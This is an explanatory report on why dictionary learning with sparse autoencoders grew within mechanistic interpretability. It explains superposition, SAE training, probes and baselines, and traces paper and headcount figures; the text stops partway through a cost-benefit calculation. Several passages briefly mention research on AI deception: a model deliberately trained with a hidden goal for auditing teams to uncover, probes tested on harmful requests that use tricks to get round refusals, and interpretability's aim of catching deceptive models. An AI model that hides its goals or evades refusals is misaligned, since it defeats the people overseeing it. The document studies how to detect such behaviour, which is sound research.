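# Why alignment research agendas grow for reasons other than their results

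## What counts as a non-evidential driver, and how dictionary learning works

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. They divide their effort among research agendas, which are lines of work that several people or teams pursue at once with a shared goal and shared methods. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour, contains several agendas. One of them, dictionary learning with sparse autoencoders, grew very quickly after 2023.

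Agendas compete for researchers, grants and computing power. Outsiders who cannot judge the technical work may take an agenda's size as a sign of merit, but whether they should depends on why it grew. An agenda can gain people because its methods work, or because it has an appealing story, admired advocates, free software or open jobs, all of which might attract people to a method that did not work.

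### The signs of growth

An agenda's growth can be measured by the number of people working on it, the papers they publish, and the funding and computing power they use. The figures for people are rough. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin said that probably a handful of people had worked on mechanistic interpretability five years earlier, and potentially hundreds did at the time of the interview. His guest Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, put the current number at a couple of hundred, but neither cited a headcount.

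Papers are easier to trace. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen variants of the basic sparse autoencoder, all from papers dated 2024 or 2025. Money is harder to trace because companies do much of the work and rarely publish what a research team costs. Commissioned work occasionally reveals who paid for it. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gathered the views of 29 researchers on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

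The clearest example involving computing power is Gemma Scope, a suite of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Nanda's team trained on Google's open Gemma 2 models and released for free. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the project took about 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite a lower figure from the paper that accompanied the release, over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. The two figures may differ in what they include. Even the lower one is very large for interpretability research, which had usually used little computing power.

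None of these signs distinguishes the growth of one agenda from the growth of AI research as a whole. The number of papers on an agenda can rise every year while its share of the field shrinks, so comparing it with neighbouring agendas is more informative than counting its papers.

### The test

In this report, a "non-evidential driver" is a force that makes a research agenda grow about equally whether or not its methods work. The term is not an established one. Growth from such a force is not evidence about the methods. If a force would have been much weaker had the methods been useless, the growth it produced is some evidence that they work. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the growth is if the methods work than if they are useless.

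"Useless" has to mean useless for a particular purpose. A technique that fails at detecting harmful requests may still help researchers find something they did not know to look for. For alignment, the relevant purposes are downstream tasks, meaning practical jobs such as detecting harmful requests or uncovering a model's hidden goal. The words "as strongly" also matter, because many forces depend only partly on merit. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude, then turned it up until the chatbot brought the bridge into almost every answer. The method had to find something for this demonstration to exist. But as Nanda pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview, an audience that saw only this success could not know whether the same trick would work for the Statue of Liberty. People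 would have been just as excited if the bridge had been a lucky case.

Nobody can rerun history with a useless method to see whether an agenda would have grown anyway, so the evidence has to be indirect. It helps to check whether the force was already at work, and the agenda already growing, before any relevant result existed, since a result cannot explain earlier growth. It also helps to check whether the same force pushed other agendas just as hard.

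The test sorts the candidate explanations into three groups. Results on tasks that matter are evidential. In Nanda's example, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team with access to a sparse autoencoder won. A useless tool would have given that team no advantage, so researchers who took up the method because of this result were responding to the method's merit.

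Tractability is how readily a problem yields well-defined projects with quick feedback. Sparse autoencoders are tractable in this sense. Nanda explained that nobody can write down a precise definition of "interpretable", but a mathematical definition of "sparse" is easy, and researchers can optimise what they can define. Each training run produces a number that they can try to improve in the next. People disagree about whether tractability is a reason to expect useful results or only papers, so it gets its own group. Sharkey and colleagues use "streetlight interpretability" for a related habit in the study of circuits, the parts of a network that jointly perform a task. Researchers chose tasks because they were simple to define and study, which gave a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be.

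The remaining drivers are unrelated to merit. They include an attractive story, the reputation of the people who tell it, free tools, training programmes' need for projects that a newcomer can finish in a few months, and hiring by companies that watch each other. Each can be just as strong when a method has never outperformed a simpler one.

Calling a driver non-evidential does not imply that anyone is irrational or dishonest. A doctoral student who picks the agenda with the best software and the most available supervisors makes a sensible choice, and a company that starts a team because its rival has one may be guarding against a real risk. People who supply such a driver can also be careful about its limits. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper that accompanied Gemma Scope stated that many of the suite's learned directions probably overlap, and that 30 million of them would not amount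 to 30 million features. A useful method can grow for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Non-evidential drivers therefore make an agenda's size weaker evidence of its merit, which has to be judged on other evidence.

### Activations, features and superposition

Applying the test to dictionary learning requires knowing what the technique produces and what would count as success. A language model processes text in short pieces, passing each piece through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in experiments, the list passed from layer to layer has 512 entries. Researchers can read every entry, but nobody knows in advance what any of them means.

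Early researchers hoped that each entry, or neuron, would stand for one thing, but in language models this mostly failed. Shu and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which makes it what researchers call polysemantic. Some researchers responded by looking for meaning in directions instead of single entries. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a mixture of entries in fixed proportions. For example, in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

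Researchers use "feature" to mean a direction in activation space that they take to represent one concept. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They treated a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that this was slightly circular.

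The same paper made the case for superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, but if the angles only need to be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, which *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calculates for five features in a plane. Their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a reading along either one gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31.

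These errors are tolerable when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is. If only one of the five features is present, a reading along its neighbour gives 0.31 instead of 0. A network can remove that error by subtracting, say, 0.35 from every reading and setting negative results to 0, which also shrinks the true reading from 1 to 0.65. This method fails when many features are present at once and their small errors add up.

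Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still left open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice.

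### The sparse autoencoder step by step

If superposition holds, a network represents its features as overlapping directions in its activation space, with more features than the space has dimensions. Dictionary learning tries to recover these directions by looking for a large set of them, called the dictionary, such that each activation is a sum of only a few. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot do this because they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions.

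Researchers most often use a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for dictionary learning. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. *Position* (2025), a paper on where SAEs are most useful, describes early SAEs that learned features such as edges from images. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were later among the first to apply SAEs to the activations of language models. An SAE processes an activation, now commonly written x, in two steps.

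The encoder turns the activation into a code f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc holds one row for each direction in the dictionary, and multiplying it by x measures how far the activation points along each row. The vector b_enc shifts these measurements up or down. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so most entries of f can be exactly zero. The code is longer than the activation. In their main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues made it twice as long, so an activation of 512 numbers gives a code of 1,024.

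The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction of the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in f, then sums the results and adds a constant offset b_dec. Researchers call the entries of f latents to avoid assuming that each one matches a real feature of the network.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over millions of activations to make this loss as small as possible:

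loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The other term penalizes the total size of the code, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. Shu and colleagues explain that a high λ forces more entries to zero but loses information, while a low λ gives an accurate reconstruction but leaves more nonzero entries, which makes the code harder to interpret.

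Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise, the SAE could double the length of every direction and halve every entry of f, which would halve the penalty without making the code any sparser.

A small example shows what the penalty does. Take activations with only two entries, and a dictionary of three directions of length 1 that lie at 120 degrees to one another:

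d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Triangles of this kind were among the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks. Let the activation be twice d₁, so x = (2, 0), and ignore the offsets. The code (2, 0, 0) rebuilds it exactly. So does (3, 1, 1). Three directions at 120 degrees cancel when added together, and one extra unit of each therefore changes nothing:

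3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = (3 − 0.5 − 0.5, 0.87 − 0.87) = (2, 0)

Both codes have zero squared error, so only the penalty distinguishes them. It is 2λ for (2, 0, 0) and 5λ for (3, 1, 1), so training favours (2, 0, 0). More generally, any code of the form (2 + t, t, t) rebuilds the activation with a penalty of (2 + 3t)λ. Since entries can't be negative, the penalty is smallest at t = 0. An encoder whose rows are the same three directions produces (2, 0, 0) directly. It computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros.

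In this example, the SAE also underestimates the strength of d₁. If it uses d₁ alone with strength a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE's estimate is 1.9, although the true strength is 2. Several of the thirteen variants that Shu and colleagues list are designed to remove this shrinkage.

A more serious problem is that the penalty builds in an assumption that few features are active at once. Suppose all three features were present, at strengths 3, 1 and 1. The activation would again be (2, 0), and the SAE would again favour (2, 0, 0), which has almost no error but is wrong about which features are present. Something similar happens in practice with related concepts. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours the example of the word "elephant", which both means elephant and starts with E. The penalty is larger for two active latents than for one, so an SAE can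 reduce it by folding the initial letter into the elephant latent. That leaves a direction for "starts with E, except for elephant", perhaps with a list of other exceptions, which is sparse but isn't a concept anyone would look for.

### Probes and baselines

An SAE is trained without a list of concepts and produces thousands or millions of unlabelled directions. A person or another language model then has to read the texts on which each direction is active and guess what those texts have in common. With a linear probe, the researcher instead chooses a concept in advance, such as "this request is harmful", collects examples with and without it, and records the model's activation on each. A simple classifier then learns a weight for every entry of the activation, so that the weighted sum plus a constant is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Each concept needs its own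 classifier, which is quick to train.

Probes find only what someone thought to look for, and they need carefully labelled data. They also show only correlation. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input can be read linearly even from networks with random weights, so a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the concept. To show that it does, a researcher has to change the activation and observe a change in the output.

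A baseline is the simpler method that a new method must beat to show that it adds something, so what a comparison shows depends on the baseline chosen. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each of their SAE's directions in words, then scored how well the description predicted the direction's activity on other text. Their baselines were individual entries of the activation, random directions, and two older statistical decompositions, principal and independent component analysis. The SAE's directions scored clearly higher in the early layers, about the same as independent component analysis by layer 4, and barely better than the baselines in the final layer. This is evidence that SAEs find more describable directions than other methods that work without labels. It doesn't show whether the directions do any practical job better than a probe would.

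When researchers can name the concept they are looking for, a probe is the natural baseline for an SAE, and a hard one to beat. Nanda's team tested both on detecting harmful requests, including requests with new tricks to get round the model's refusals, and the probes did far better. A probe has nothing to train on when the target is a hidden goal that nobody has guessed, and SAEs have won some comparisons in that setting. Sharkey and colleagues regard a fair comparison with relevant baselines, on real tasks that weren't picked to make the method look good, as the highest standard for an interpretability tool. In early 2025 they wrote that such comparisons were still relatively uncommon.

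Much of the literature instead reported how well SAEs reconstruct activations, which is natural to measure because training minimises reconstruction error and every SAE produces a figure. But a good figure is hard to translate into usefulness. Nanda said that a result such as "90% of the performance preserved" has little meaning by itself, because nobody knows whether catching deception would take 90% or 99%, or whether preserved performance is closely related to catching deception. The choice of unit also affects how good a result looks. When OpenAI researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

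A smaller error does not guarantee a better dictionary either. Sharkey and colleagues describe the extreme case, a dictionary so large that every activation has its own latent, which would have no error but explain nothing. Squared error also rewards an SAE for capturing the directions in which activations vary most, even when that variation hardly affects the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents near one such direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used two. Scrambling that direction after the first piece of text barely changed the model's output.

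Measures other than reconstruction also have weaknesses. Shi and colleagues report that in 2026 one group trained SAEs whose directions could hardly move from their random starting positions. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common measures of quality, but did worse at controlling a specific behaviour through edits to a few latents. Rising scores on those common measures could therefore have drawn researchers to the method even if training had discovered nothing about the network. The editing task is better evidence because the learned directions improved performance on it.

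## How dictionary learning grew, set against what had been shown

Researchers took up sparse dictionary learning in large numbers in 2024, but the basic method is much older. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field for the general problem, and several groups applied the technique to word embeddings between 2015 and 2019. One such decomposition split the list of numbers for "apple" into weighted directions for dessert, organism, fruit, mobile technology and a remainder. Comparing each stage of investment with what had been demonstrated by then shows which results the newcomers could have been responding to.

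### A dictionary for BERT in 2021

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) moved the technique from word embeddings to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The project was small, with four authors studying one existing model, a 12-layer version of Google's BERT. But two of the authors were prominent, Olshausen and Yann LeCun. LeCun, of Facebook AI Research and New York University, is among the best-known researchers in machine learning.

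"Transformer visualization via dictionary learning" describes a single dictionary learned from the activations of all the layers. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method had no encoder to compute each activation's code in one step, so an iterative algorithm searched for a good sparse code. Because the layers shared a dictionary, the researchers could follow a direction through the network. At the input, the words that most strongly activated one direction were instances of "left" in several senses. By layer 4 they were all "left" as a verb, as in "he left his family".

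The researchers checked this on a corpus with human labels for parts of speech. A classifier that used only the strength of this direction at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses, of 96.5%. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, and an older tagger scored 94.1%. The evidence is narrow because the test covered one word and the competitors were general taggers, but it did compare a dictionary direction with supervised methods on a labelled task. The main results of the 2023 papers rested on comparisons with other unsupervised directions.

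Yun and colleagues objected that probes find only the structure researchers expect, which later became a central argument for SAEs. They found unexpected patterns with their dictionary, such as a direction for converted measurements like "56 inches (140 cm)", and built a website where readers could browse the results.

The 2021 paper does not seem to have started a wave of work like that of 2024, but the evidence is indirect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, the earliest from 2023. Its search concentrated on 2024 to 2026, so it could easily have missed a few earlier studies. Later researchers did know of the 2021 paper, and Cunningham and colleagues called their own approach similar to it. Some outsiders thought newcomers drew on older work more than they admitted. *Mechanistic?*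 (2024) cites a 2023 tweet in which Shauli Ravfogel complained that many claims in a post were already in the literature, apart from "the autoencoder bit".

### Two papers in 2023

In 2022, toy-model experiments by Elhage and colleagues gave researchers a specific reason to expect overlapping features inside language models. An interim report on using sparse autoencoders to separate these features followed on 13 December 2022, according to *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. Two full papers appeared in autumn 2023.

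Cunningham and four colleagues worked with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their affiliations included the fellowship programme MATS. GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction, and the direction's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity, so a perfect description would score 1. They reported the first five directions in one dictionary without selecting them for quality. Among them, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. The average of the five was about 0.31. Directions with such scores can be easier to describe than the baselines but still far from fully explained.

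They also tested whether the directions affected the model's output. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", Pythia-410M should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the strengths of the dictionary directions. They copied some of those strengths into the run on the original sentence and measured how closely its predictions approached those for the Vanessa version. Producing the same change took fewer and smaller edits with SAE directions than with directions from principal component analysis. But dictionaries with a heavier sparsity penalty reconstructed activations less accurately, which limited how close the edited predictions could get.

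Anthropic published the other paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues), in October 2023. Its roughly two dozen authors studied a one-layer language model whose central part had 512 neurons. They had first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up because individual neurons still mixed concepts. Mixing can lower a model's loss. Suppose there are four equally common features, each calling for a different next word, and one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron even though no features overlap.

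This left dictionary learning. Stronger iterative methods existed, but the Anthropic team chose the sparse autoencoder (SAE) because it could process very large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful search might recover features that the model could not access. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and focused on one with 4,096. They set aside 460 of those directions because they were never or almost never active.

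Three tests compared the remaining directions with neurons. In the first, one author rated samples without knowing whether they came from a neuron or a direction. The samples covered weak as well as strong activity, since many neurons look consistent only when strongly active. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median direction scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The work was slow, so the rater scored only 412 samples from 162 neurons and directions. In the second test, Claude wrote descriptions and used them to predict activity on new text, and its predictions were much better for directions than for neurons. In the third, a model used a description to judge which words a direction or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for directions and 58% for neurons, where guessing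 would give 50%.

All three tests support the claim that SAE directions are easier to understand than neurons, but they cannot show whether any of the simpler decompositions that Cunningham and colleagues used as baselines would have done as well.

Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's work the dictionary captured. Removing the neurons' output makes the model predict text worse. Replacing that output with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 79% of the loss with the 4,096-direction dictionary and 94.5% with the largest. They warned against reading too much into these percentages, partly because the remaining fraction might take ever more features to explain. As a control, they shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its directions responded to a single word or word fragment, and they could not make much sense of the others.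 They concluded that the trained model had structure that the text alone did not supply, though they based this on inspecting the directions.

The most persuasive findings were ones nobody had looked for, such as the directions for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one direction for it, while the 4,096-direction dictionary had three. One responded more strongly to letters, another responded more strongly to digits, and the third responded to strings that encoded ordinary text.

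The team reported that they had looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, as test error does elsewhere in machine learning, and had found nothing satisfactory. They also reported that more training data made the directions subjectively sharper. Researchers who scaled the method up in 2024 therefore had evidence that SAEs found describable directions in small models and some evidence that those directions affected outputs, but no agreed measure of success.

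### Millions of features in 2024

Anthropic published its next major paper on 21 May 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of the earlier paper on the Pythia models, was now among Anthropic's authors. According to online notes on the paper, its three dictionaries had 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions, all trained on activations from the middle of the network. The largest was about 260 times the size of the largest dictionary from the previous October.

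The team first examined directions they had selected by hand, including the Golden Gate Bridge direction behind the public demonstration, and then used automated descriptions to check how interpretable the rest were. They reported directions related to security flaws in code, bias, deception, flattery and dangerous weapons. Unlike a direction for apostrophes, these made the work look relevant to safety. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* cautioned that the existence of such directions proves little, because a model can represent lies without being inclined to tell them. It also called the research very preliminary.

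In June, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The team trained the 16-million-latent SAE mentioned in the previous section on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, the short pieces in which a model reads text. They used a variant from 2013 that controls sparsity directly by keeping the k largest entries of the code and setting the others to zero, instead of penalizing the code's size. For the three-direction example in the previous section, with k = 1, it would keep only d₁. Without the penalty, the best strength is exactly 2 instead of the ordinary SAE's 1.9. The researcher still has to choose k, so the assumption that few features are active remains.

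Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead latents, those that are never active, and found that reconstruction improved in a regular way as the SAE grew. This kind of pattern, called a scaling law, helps a company decide whether to pay for a larger SAE because the company can predict the improvement. Here, improvement meant lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, a measure with the weaknesses already described. The team also proposed several other measures, checking whether an SAE recovered features that researchers expected to exist, whether short explanations accounted for when a latent was active, and whether changing a latent affected only a few of the model's predictions. They released their code, a viewer, and SAEs for open models.

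Google DeepMind added to the investment that year with Gemma Scope, the free suite described in the previous section. By then the technique was fashionable. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher who blogs as agarriga recalls that interpretability researchers were excited about SAEs in 2023 and especially in 2024.

### Which baseline tests existed by the end of 2024

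The comparisons in the 2023 papers mostly measured how easy the directions were to describe. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate this from whether a direction is part of the model's actual computation and whether it helps with a practical task. They also grade the evidence for each kind of claim. For descriptions, they rate labels based on selected examples as weak evidence and correct predictions on new text as moderate evidence. By that standard, the automated scores of 2023 were moderate evidence for the descriptions.

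Evidence about computation was harder to interpret. A successful edit shows that changing an activation changes the output, but the model may not ordinarily use the edited direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in a paper that appeared at a 2024 conference. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate it with an activation of three numbers, of which the model adds up only the second and third to produce its output:

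input A: (2, 0, 1), output 0 + 1 = 1

input B: (0, 0, 0), output 0 + 0 = 0

The third number causes the difference in output, while the second is zero for both inputs. If a researcher studies the direction that mixes the first and second numbers equally, and copies A's component along it into B, B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, matching A. The output rises only because the edit activates the second number, which the model had not used for either input. B's third number is still zero. Copying strengths from one sentence to another, as in the Vanessa experiment, is therefore better evidence that a direction can control a model than that the model normally relies on it.

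Practical tests had begun by late 2024, with discouraging signs. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe mixed results from Farrell and colleagues, who suppressed SAE directions to remove a model's knowledge of several topics. They also cite O'Brien and colleagues, who amplified a direction for refusing requests, which can damage unrelated abilities. SAEBench, a set of common tests for SAEs, came out in December 2024, according to Shu and colleagues. One of its tests, described by agarriga, checks whether a few latents can predict something simple, such as whether a word starts with A.

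A detailed comparison of SAEs with ordinary probes came only after the main scaling projects, when Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues published *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* in February 2025. Another comparison with supervised methods, again by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, appeared at a conference later that year. Conference papers usually circulate as drafts first, so some researchers may have known of such results in 2024. Still, companies had already trained SAEs with tens of millions of latents by the time Sharkey and colleagues noted the shortage of fair comparisons in early 2025.

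### Counting papers and people

A yearly count from a single search covering 2021 to 2026 would be the best measure of the growth in papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2025) contains the nearest substitutes, which are a selection of 138 studies and counts from the Web of Science, an index of academic publications. The Web of Science counts cover mechanistic interpretability as a whole, but they allow a comparison with explainable AI, the older and larger field that studies how to make AI decisions understandable.

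| Year | SAE studies selected by Lamsiyah and colleagues | "Mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science | "Explainable artificial intelligence" in Web of Science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 0 | – | – |
| 2022 | 0 | 3 | 934 |
| 2023 | 1 | 9 | 1,274 |
| 2024 | 18 | 23 | 1,963 |
| 2025 | 53 | – | – |
| 2026, to 12 October | 66 | – | – |

Between 2022 and 2024, publications on explainable AI roughly doubled, while those on mechanistic interpretability rose almost eightfold, from three. Growth in explainable AI therefore cannot account for the whole increase, although the exact ratio means little with such a small starting number.

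The SAE column needs more caution. Lamsiyah and colleagues collected 199 records from several databases, kept those that fitted their survey, and state that the result is not a growth curve. They also date each study by the version they cite. They date Cunningham and colleagues' September 2023 paper to 2024 and the June 2024 OpenAI paper to 2025. This moves part of the 2024 surge into 2025 and makes the agenda look less active in 2023 and 2024 than it was.

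The same delay complicates the 2026 figures. The total was already higher than for all of 2025, but some of the 2026 papers began as 2025 preprints. Studies of speech, images and other non-text data rose from 1 to 11, while all other topics together rose only from 52 to 55, so most of the increase came from extending SAEs to new kinds of data. The survey shows no sign of a collapse in publications after the negative results of 2025.

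Data on headcounts is scarcer. In *Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah, Carter and colleagues (April 2024) estimated that perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide focused on mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's team accounted for 17. It had hired 10 people during 2023 and expected to keep growing. Much of this expansion was therefore under way before anyone had published SAE results on a commercial model, though the team may have seen promising results internally before publishing them.

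*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that technical AI safety as a whole had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Fifty positions would be a sixth of the first total and a twelfth of the second, although the two estimates may use different definitions. The post ranks interpretability among the three largest categories of technical safety work and finds that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. Nanda's later estimate of a couple of hundred people in mechanistic interpretability is much higher than 50, but he was not counting only full-time positions, so the difference does not measure growth.

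None of these counts shows how many people worked on SAEs in particular. Headcounts include people studying circuits or probes, and counts of full-time positions exclude many students. The Web of Science is a poor guide to a field whose influential papers often appear as preprints or on company websites. Anthropic published both of its main SAE papers on its own research site. Paper counts also count a workshop experiment the same as a dictionary of 34 million directions, and they omit unpublished company work. The growth in 2024 is clear enough from the scale of the projects and the number of teams, but its size in people or money is not known.

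### Why 2024 and not 2021?

Results alone do not easily explain the contrast with 2021. Yun and colleagues already had a dictionary that found unexpected patterns in a transformer and matched a supervised model on one labelled test. By 2024 researchers had far more directions from far larger models, but still few tests of whether those directions worked better than a probe on practical tasks. Fame alone does not explain the contrast either, since LeCun co-wrote the 2021 paper.

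Several other things had changed. The superposition hypothesis gave a reason why the directions should exist, and the SAE's encoder made it practical to look for them in billions of activations. The purpose was also different, since Yun and colleagues presented a visualization tool for language researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues opened their paper with the danger that AI systems might deceive people. By 2024 there were also company teams to fund the work, free SAEs to download and a growing number of newcomers looking for projects. Some of these changes improved the method's prospects, and others would have attracted people to it even if its prospects had stayed the same. Any explanation of the growth has to account for why similar ideas drew little attention in 2021 but spread in 2024.

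## The view that the growth was a reasonable bet

The simplest explanation of the growth is that researchers saw a promising method and tried it. People who hold this view can grant that few tests against simpler methods existed by 2024, because a bet can be worth making before anyone knows how it will turn out. They can also say that dictionary learning spread in 2024 and not in 2021 because by then it looked more likely to work and the possible gain looked larger.

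### Surprising results and a large possible gain

Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that when he entered the field, he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable. Then he came across work by Chris Olah, later his boss at Anthropic, who had found neurons in image models that detected curves, and others that responded to all kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. Nanda went on to study a small model trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. By examining its weights, he discovered that it solved the problem with Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, which he had not expected. He began to think researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model. He thought they might well fail, but that the chance of getting very far justified the attempt.

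SAEs seemed to bring that goal closer. Nanda said he would not have predicted the three base64 directions that Anthropic found in 2023, least of all in a one-layer model. He thought SAEs "could be a game changer" and were worth a lot of effort, because if researchers could turn any activation into a list of concepts and automate the labelling, they could use the result for almost everything they wanted from interpretability. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on his team wrote that the best justification for the field's large investment had been the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability.

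At least one sceptic was surprised too. In August 2023, two months before Anthropic's first SAE paper, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. In a later review of the post, he admitted that he had not expected SAEs to work so well, because friends had tried the general idea and it had not seemed to work. He guessed that computing power had made a difference. His surprise is in one way better evidence than Nanda's, since he had publicly argued the opposite. But he also wrote in the review that he still could not name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat more classical ones at a practical task on a realistic model. He was surprised by how much SAEs could find, which does not show that anyone could put the findings to use.

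A bet on these grounds was partly a response to merit, since Charbel-Raphaël would have had no reason to revise his view if SAEs had produced only noise. But the size of the possible gain is not evidence of merit, because a method that might make language models transparent attracts people whether or not it can do so. Nanda also gave his account after his team had turned to other work, and people often remember their reasons as tidier than they were. He did not claim that everyone in the field had weighed the bet carefully, and he called the popularity of SAEs in 2024 "a bit of a craze".

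The same reasoning partly explains the contrast with 2021. Nanda admired the 2021 dictionary for BERT and regretted that Facebook's researchers had not continued the work. But they had less reason to continue than Anthropic had in 2023, because the superposition experiments of 2022 had not yet been done.

### Well-scoped projects and quick feedback

Some problems in alignment are very hard to turn into projects. A researcher could spend a year on the question of what a system far more capable than people ought to want without learning whether the work was on the right track, whereas every run of training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a score. Nanda pointed out that interpretability is also cheap by the standards of AI research, because researchers do not have to train the language model. An SAE is one of the more expensive tools, but researchers can reuse it many times after training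 it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended this way of choosing problems in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post. He thought it was a mistake to demand that interpretability researchers say in advance how their work would reduce risk, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo complained that alignment researchers reason too much backwards from the outcome they want and too little forwards from investigations that give useful feedback. He considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought that was enough to justify it.

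This could explain much of the growth even without fashion or money. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post on the same forums, proposes that commercial incentives favour interpretability because it could help companies build better products. But a student with a few months and a small computing budget would find SAE projects attractive regardless of what companies hoped to gain. Ngo defended the research, but based on Charbel-Raphaël's figures for junior researchers' projects, he thought people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

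### What a trial is worth

The remaining argument is that researchers have to try a method to learn whether it works, and that some methods have to be tried at scale. An invented example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a new method has a 10% chance of working and takes 100 researcher-years to develop fully. If it works, it does as much good as 300 researcher-years of other alignment work, and if it doesn't, it does no good.

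Committing to full development straight away is a bad bet:

0.1 × 300 − 100 = −70

Now suppose that a trial costing c researcher-years shows whether the method works, and that researchers stop if it doesn't. They pay for full development only in the one case in ten where it brings a net gain of 200:

0.1 × (300 − 100) − c = 20 − c

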